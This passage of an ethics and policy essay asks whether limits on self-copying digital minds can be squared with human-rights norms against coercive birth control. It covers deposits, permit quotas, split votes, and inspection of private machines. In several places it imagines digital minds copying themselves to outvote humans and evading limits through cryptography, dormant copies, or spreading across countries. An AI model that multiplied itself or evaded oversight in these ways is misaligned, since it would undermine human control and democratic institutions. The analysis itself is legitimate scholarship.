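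The vote also raises the question of who belongs to the "community" in the responsibility clause, a term governments never defined. The better reading, though it is an inference, is that a mind answers to the community as it stood before the copying, including the people whom the copies would outvote. If the community instead meant everyone alive, a mind that had made 9 billion copies of itself could meet its responsibilities by pleasing those copies, since they would be most of the community. This can't be what the word requires.

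### Conscience at one generation a day

Hardin predicted that selection would erode restraint in having children. The prediction failed for humans, partly because many children of large families chose to have small families themselves. A copy starts with its original's attitudes, so copies of a mind that copies itself freely would mostly do the same. A generation might also last only a day, so selection could erode restraint much faster.

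Suppose an appeal to conscience persuades 990 of 1,000 minds not to copy themselves, for the community's sake, while the other 10 double in number every day. After seven days there are 1,280 copiers, and they are the majority. After fourteen days they make up more than 99 per cent of the population, even though none of the 990 has changed its mind.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that economic growth was outpacing this kind of selection among humans. Uploads would remove the delay, so mainly economics and politics would limit how fast values evolved. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, without regulation, this evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces fastest "in the very short run".

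Exact copying can also protect restraint. If all 1,000 minds copy themselves only when the community needs more workers, their copies will be just as restrained, whereas a human family might by chance have a careless child. So conscience could last much longer among copies than among people, provided that every mind starts with it. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold norms protecting humans and would pass those norms on when they design later generations.

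A single exception could defeat this restraint. One mind that doubled daily would outnumber 8 billion restrained ones after 33 days, if it could get the hardware. Somebody might build such a mind on purpose, or a restrained copy might change its outlook after a year of separate life. The restrained minds and their human allies could stop the copier by owning most of the computers and refusing to rent them to it, but they would lose a good deal of income. A copier willing to live on very little can spend nearly all its earnings on rent, so it can often outbid minds that want a comfortable life.

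Self-interest would limit copying to some extent. Hanson expected that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, since each additional copy working as a lawyer, for example, lowers the pay of the others. This works for a family with a rare skill, but fails once a rival family is willing to undercut it. Self-interest also doesn't limit copying where extra copies help the family, as they do with the public fund and in elections.

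Rawls thought that people have reason to accept fair terms because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and short of resources. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this reasoning would apply as well to an artificial person. It might exist indefinitely and in as many copies as it could find computing for, so it might need other people's cooperation much less. It would still depend on electricity, which it shares with everybody else. But if that dependence is weak, a copying mind's restraint would rest more on conscience than a human's does.

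### More minds and more wealth

Copies would burden others, but they would also produce things. In a country short of doctors, a digital doctor might do more for the community by making a hundred copies than by making none. In that case, the responsibility clause could favour more copies.

In Hanson's growth model, with assumptions he considered conservative, the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years once computers could do human work. Human wages would fall, but people who kept a constant share of the world's capital could rapidly become richer. Wages would rise too if customers' demand for human workers in some jobs kept a small constant share of output going to human labour.

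The economist Bryan Caplan argues at Econlib that the Malthusian model, in which population outgrows the economy and wages sink to near subsistence, has failed badly for biological humans but fits minds that can copy themselves. In another Econlib post he says he and Hanson nearly agree that humans would keep consuming well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. Owners of capital would do well in that future, but a human who owned nothing and lived on wages would do even worse than the copies, because human subsistence costs more than a copy's.

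Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about sharing. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to digital minds that get more benefit from the same resources, and giving 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest that the third might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. At the growth rate in Hanson's model, output would grow ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, and 0.01 per cent of it would then equal everything the world produces today.

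*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" never explains its figure of 90 per cent. The reasoning is presumably that more money does little for people who are already very rich. The essay points out that Bostrom himself had earlier suggested that people in such a world might find expensive new ways to live far better, in which case having only a small share would leave them worse off than it seems.

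The same essay questions how much follows from population size alone. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than any human, and they list fast reproduction as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. But a population can be huge without any of its members being efficient. If a digital mind cost as much to support as a person and got as much out of life, 72 billion of them would together have nine times the claim of 8 billion people, yet a dollar would do no more good for a digital mind than for a person. This objection weakens the case for moving resources from people to digital minds, but under equal payments the digital minds would still receive nine times as much in total.

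The essay also notes that there is little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to run. Shulman and Bostrom call it plausible and rely mainly on the long fall in hardware prices. If they are wrong, and a mind costs $200 a day to run while a person can live on $100, copies wouldn't undercut human lawyers and there would be fairly few of them. Low running costs matter much less for elections, because the copies need to run only on polling day. At $200 each, ten million copies would cost $2 billion, which a large company could afford.

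## Could limits on copying respect the rule against coercion?

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by imagining humans with the same abilities. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would then restrict how fast people could reproduce, because a few people who made huge numbers of children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. If that restriction would be acceptable for people with reactors, a similar one may be acceptable for minds that copy themselves.

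A reactor that produced one baby every five minutes would make about 105,000 a year, so fewer than 1,300 parents running one constantly could match all the births in the world today. Few people would defend an unlimited right to use such a machine. But societies have accepted birth limits that were wrong, as India did during the Emergency, so the test has to be what people would be justified in accepting, not what they would in fact accept. The reactor is also an imperfect analogy for copies, because a reactor baby needs years of care while a copy can work on its first day. Copies would therefore threaten the welfare system less and elections more.

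The argument behind the test appeared earlier, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The chapter lists facts about human reproduction that need not hold for machines. A child gets a mix of two parents' genes, and the parents have little control over its character. Pregnancy takes nine months, and growing up takes fifteen to twenty years. Children inherit none of their parents' skills, and evolution has given parents feelings that make them care for their young.

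These facts allow two rules to coexist: people decide for themselves how many children to have, and society supports children whose parents can't or won't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that wants the largest clan possible. Its copies want the same, so they copy themselves too, until the clan can't pay for its electricity. If the welfare system steps in and the clan still grows faster than the economy, either uploads die or somebody limits their copying. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that such rules are "mid-level" principles, which serve deeper values only while certain facts hold. They deny that this is moral relativism.

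The rule against coercion depends only partly on those facts. Letting couples have as many children as they choose is much easier when births are slow. But the ban on forced sterilisation doesn't depend on birth rates, because operating on people against their will would be wrong however fast they reproduced.

### Three standards from the law on births

In General Comment 19, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected family planning policies that are "discriminatory or compulsory", which gives two standards for judging a limit on copying. Article 25(2) of the Universal Declaration adds a third by giving all children the same social protection, "whether born in or out of wedlock".

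Applying these standards to copies is an inference. But the reason behind Article 25(2) is that nobody chooses the circumstances of their own birth, and that seems to apply to copies too, at least to those that had no part in the decision to make them.

### Paying in advance

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a similar rule requiring the maker to set aside enough to guarantee the new mind an adequate quality of life without further transfers.

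Suppose a copy needs $5 a day for hardware, or $1,825 a year. If its money earns 4 per cent a year, a deposit of about $45,600 would support it indefinitely. If the price of computing also halved every two years, about $4,700 would be enough. But if a regulator required only $4,700 and prices did not fall, each copy would run out of money in less than three years. A cautious regulator would ask for close to $45,600 and return any surplus.

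Deposits meet the third standard well, because the money goes to the copy. They also resemble the child support that states already make parents pay. They don't limit how many copies a mind can make if it can afford the deposits, but they prevent poorer minds from copying at all. If a government required couples to show $45,600 before having a baby, it would exclude much of humanity from parenthood, and the Human Rights Committee would surely call the rule discriminatory.

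To soften this, Bostrom and colleagues would allow occasional "free" offspring, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, 1,000 minds could add 30 copies a year, so a mind would wait about 33 years for its turn. But richer minds could take all 30 places by paying deposits, unless the authority reserved some for the rest.

A deposit also works only if the mind can own money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people the right to own property and make contracts. Emma, the fictional company's AI in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cannot own property or make contracts on her own, so the rule would in effect ban her from copying herself unless the company paid. Requiring a deposit from the company is easier to justify, because the company has no reproductive rights. Bostrom and Shulman also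 note that firms may lack the parental sympathies that normally protect children.

### Permits under a quota

A rich mind could pay deposits for a million copies, and the deposits would not limit the copies' effect on wages or elections. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest allocating reproductive permits by quota. An authority would decide how many new minds could be created each year and share out the permits, perhaps letting minds that wanted no copies sell theirs.

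The authority would first have to count the minds, which would be difficult. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that the same program may run in parallel, instances may merge their memories or move between machines, and some copies may lie dormant for long periods. If every mind got an equal share, a mind might keep ten dormant copies just to collect their permits.

A mind without a permit could also get round the quota by buying faster hardware and experiencing a thousand years in one. Those would count as a thousand years of life if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that subjective time, the time a mind experiences, is what matters morally. At that speed, the mind might use as much electricity as a thousand copies.

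Rationing computing power instead would avoid some of this. Each mind would get a share and decide whether to use it for copies, speed or a longer life. The mind would choose how many offspring to have, which is closer to the "freely" in the formula than a permit is. Rationing wouldn't stop a mind from dividing its share among thousands of destitute copies, so it would need a deposit rule as well.

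A permit quota violates the rule against coercion because once a mind has used its permits, the law forbids it to make another copy, just as a two-child law forbids a third child. Defenders of a quota have to argue that the rule should change for anyone who can reproduce as fast as digital minds can, including humans who use reactors.

A quota that covered only digital minds would discriminate against them, since it could stop a simulated woman from making one copy while her human neighbour had a fourth child. A fairer rule would limit how often anyone, human or digital, could reproduce. But even a limit of one new person every three years, which few human families exceed for long, would let a population of copies double every three years, because copies can start copying at once. The rule would also need a minimum age for reproducing, perhaps eighteen years, counted as running time for digital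 minds. This would hardly affect human parents.

Some copies would still be made without permits. Deleting them would kill minds that may have done nothing wrong, and denying them support would breach the idea behind Article 25(2). Under China's one-child policy, some children born outside the limit grew up without the household registration they needed for school and health care. A better policy would support the unauthorised copy and penalise its maker, by a fine or by cancelling the maker's future permits.

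### Sharing a vote

Bostrom and colleagues see three options for a democracy in which some digital minds can vote. It can deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever pays for the most copies.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, illustrates the same problem with a story. An AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can disprove it. It has read Skinner v. Oklahoma, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and it claims a right to copy itself. Its copies want to count toward the allocation of seats in Congress, and later to vote. Calo asks whether the law should take away the right to copy or the right to vote. He offers no answer, and he doubts that such machines are coming.

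Shulman and Bostrom suggest dividing one vote among a mind and its copies, without restricting the right to copy. A mind that made 99 copies would have one hundredth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would bring no political gain. This is the least coercive of the rules, since it neither caps the number of copies nor charges for them.

It does badly on equality. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration calls for "universal and equal suffrage", and a copy with a hundredth of a vote has much less say than a neighbour with the same abilities, only because of how it came to exist. The rule seems fair while the copies think alike and are arguably still one person, but unfair once they have lived separate lives for twenty years.

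Bostrom and colleagues describe a version in which human voters also split their votes with their children. A couple and their only child would each have two thirds of a vote, while a couple and their four children would each have one third. Voters would lose influence for having siblings, which is close to what Article 25(2) was meant to prevent. The reactor test doesn't support this version, because ordinary siblings aren't duplicates.

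Another proposal, from Hanson, is to give more voting power to minds on faster computers, so that nobody gains by running many slow, cheap copies. Bostrom and colleagues object that this would favour minds rich enough to run fast.

A voting age might be more effective and less unfair. At $5 a day, ten million copies that run only on polling day cost $50 million. If each had to run for eighteen years before voting, they would cost about $330 billion at constant prices. Human children also wait that long, so no copy would have lower standing than a human of the same age. A very rich or very patient mind could still win elections by running copies for that long, so the rule would probably also need a quota.

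### Lower political weight for illegal copies

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass-replication might have more limited political power than similar minds created in other ways. The aim is to remove the incentive for making such copies and to reduce the damage.

This looks inconsistent with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's own principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, but they also hold that equal status doesn't require equal treatment. Their position is therefore consistent, but it doesn't satisfy the law on human births, because Article 25(2) is about treatment. Many legal systems once gave children born outside marriage fewer rights, partly to discourage their parents, and people rejected those laws because they punished children for their parents' conduct. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have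 the same moral status as any other baby.

A defender could point out that Article 25(2) guarantees social protection but not the vote, so a government might give illegal copies full welfare and less political power. But Article 2 forbids distinctions based on "birth" in any of the Declaration's rights, including the right to vote. Rawls's test for equal citizenship, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply to AI, also makes no exception for how someone came to exist.

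A better defence of reducing an illegal copy's vote is that the copy, unlike a baby, may remember planning the crime. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related instances might share responsibility, so the law could treat the reduced vote as punishment for the copy's own act. This works only if the copy is legally the same person as the planner, and then the two can share one vote under the ordinary rule. If the copy is someone else, it is innocent. Either way, a special penalty for illegal copies seems unnecessary.

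The penalty would be even worse for stolen minds. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. If a thief made a thousand copies of a stolen mind, this rule would take political rights from the victims.

### Bodies and hardware

Much of the objection to birth limits was about force against bodies. Skinner v. Oklahoma, the case Calo's machine cites, was about a law that let the state sterilise repeat offenders. The CEDAW committee's first statement on coercion also concerned forced operations, as did the worst abuses of India's Emergency. Refusing a mind a second server involves no forced operation.

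The nearest human parallel may be fertility treatment. Public health services often limit how many cycles of IVF they will pay for. Couples who want more may call this unfair, but few would call it coercion. A government ban on paying for IVF privately would be much closer to a birth limit. Similarly, declining to give a digital mind free computing power is a mild restriction, while forbidding it to run a copy on a computer it owns is a serious one.

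Some ways of limiting copying would be as bad as forced surgery. A government could alter a mind so that it no longer wanted descendants, or threaten to switch it off if it made a copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that governments could coerce people into mental changes to instil loyalty. A rule against coercion for digital minds should ban these methods outright, even if it allows limits on hardware.

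The rest of the objection is stronger, since the CEDAW committee's later ban on government limits made no exception for gentle methods. A mind that cares about having descendants loses something important when a government refuses to let it copy itself, even without physical force. Limits can also fall mainly on the poor or be used to shrink an unpopular group, and neither problem has much to do with bodies. So a government needs some justification for refusing computing power, though less than for forcing an operation.

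### Looking inside private computers

Unlike a pregnancy, copying isn't visible, so officials could not enforce any of these rules without knowing what was running on privately owned machines. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor such machines. For a digital mind, this monitoring would be more intrusive than a search of its home, because the computer also holds its thoughts.

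One proposal is a digital inspector with full access to a person's machine. It would report only whether a crime is taking place, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. This would protect privacy better than human police do. But the government would still decide what counted as a crime, and it could later use the inspector to look for dissidents as well as unlicensed copies. Publishing the code helps only if people can verify that the inspector on their machine is running it.

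Inspection would also benefit digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman compare it to child protection, since an owner could abuse a mind inside a computer without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to accept some inspection even without a limit on copying. To enforce a limit, officials might be able to find large clans from hardware sales and electricity use, and leave small ones alone.

Some groups could still evade limits on copying. Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide, and they note that a group spread across several countries could survive action by any one country. Threats of punishment may fail against copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or its creator. Countries with strict rules could lose business to those without them. Bostrom and colleagues think that avoiding a population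 of minds paid barely enough to keep running would take global coordination, which governments have not achieved even on birth policy for humans.

### Who sets the limit?

Humans would probably write the first rules, and they would benefit from keeping the number of digital minds small. Companies might want strict limits on minds that copy themselves but no limits on the instances that companies sell.

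The reactor test guards against some of this, because under it humans must accept any rule they impose. Tying the quota to economic growth would also stop an authority from choosing whatever number suited it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a further requirement from Rawls's theory, that respecting people means justifying the use of political power to them in terms they could see as reasonable. A limit that existed only to preserve a human majority would fail this requirement, at least for a mind that had no share in making the rule.

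But digital minds have their own reasons to want a limit. Bostrom and colleagues think that without population controls, vast numbers of new minds might receive only what they needed to work, while employers worked them as hard as possible and ended them once they were no longer profitable. A mind that cared about its copies could reasonably vote to prevent that, though its vote would be poor evidence of consent if its makers had designed it to agree. Whoever sets the first limit also affects how many digital minds can vote to revise it, so the limit should probably expire unless both humans and digital minds renew it.

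### Could governments use the argument against human families?

If fast reproduction justifies limits on digital minds, a government might say that slower reproduction justifies milder limits on people. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that human populations would face the same pressures over longer timescales and that a human group with stable values and high fertility could also come to dominate elections.

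The difference in speed is still a good reply, because slow growth has given most countries time to bring births down without compulsion, and a government with that much time doesn't need a quota. The reactor test supports this reply, because people would want the new rules only after somebody had built the reactor.

But this reply makes human reproductive freedom depend on slow growth, as the Indian judges did when they questioned the two-child rules. People who want to limit copying but keep an unconditional ban on birth limits for humans therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on numbers. The best candidate is that a government can't enforce a limit on human births without acting on women's bodies or penalising parents for children who already exist. Deposits and permits for copies could avoid both, if officials refuse the hardware before a copy exists and support any copy that is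 made anyway.
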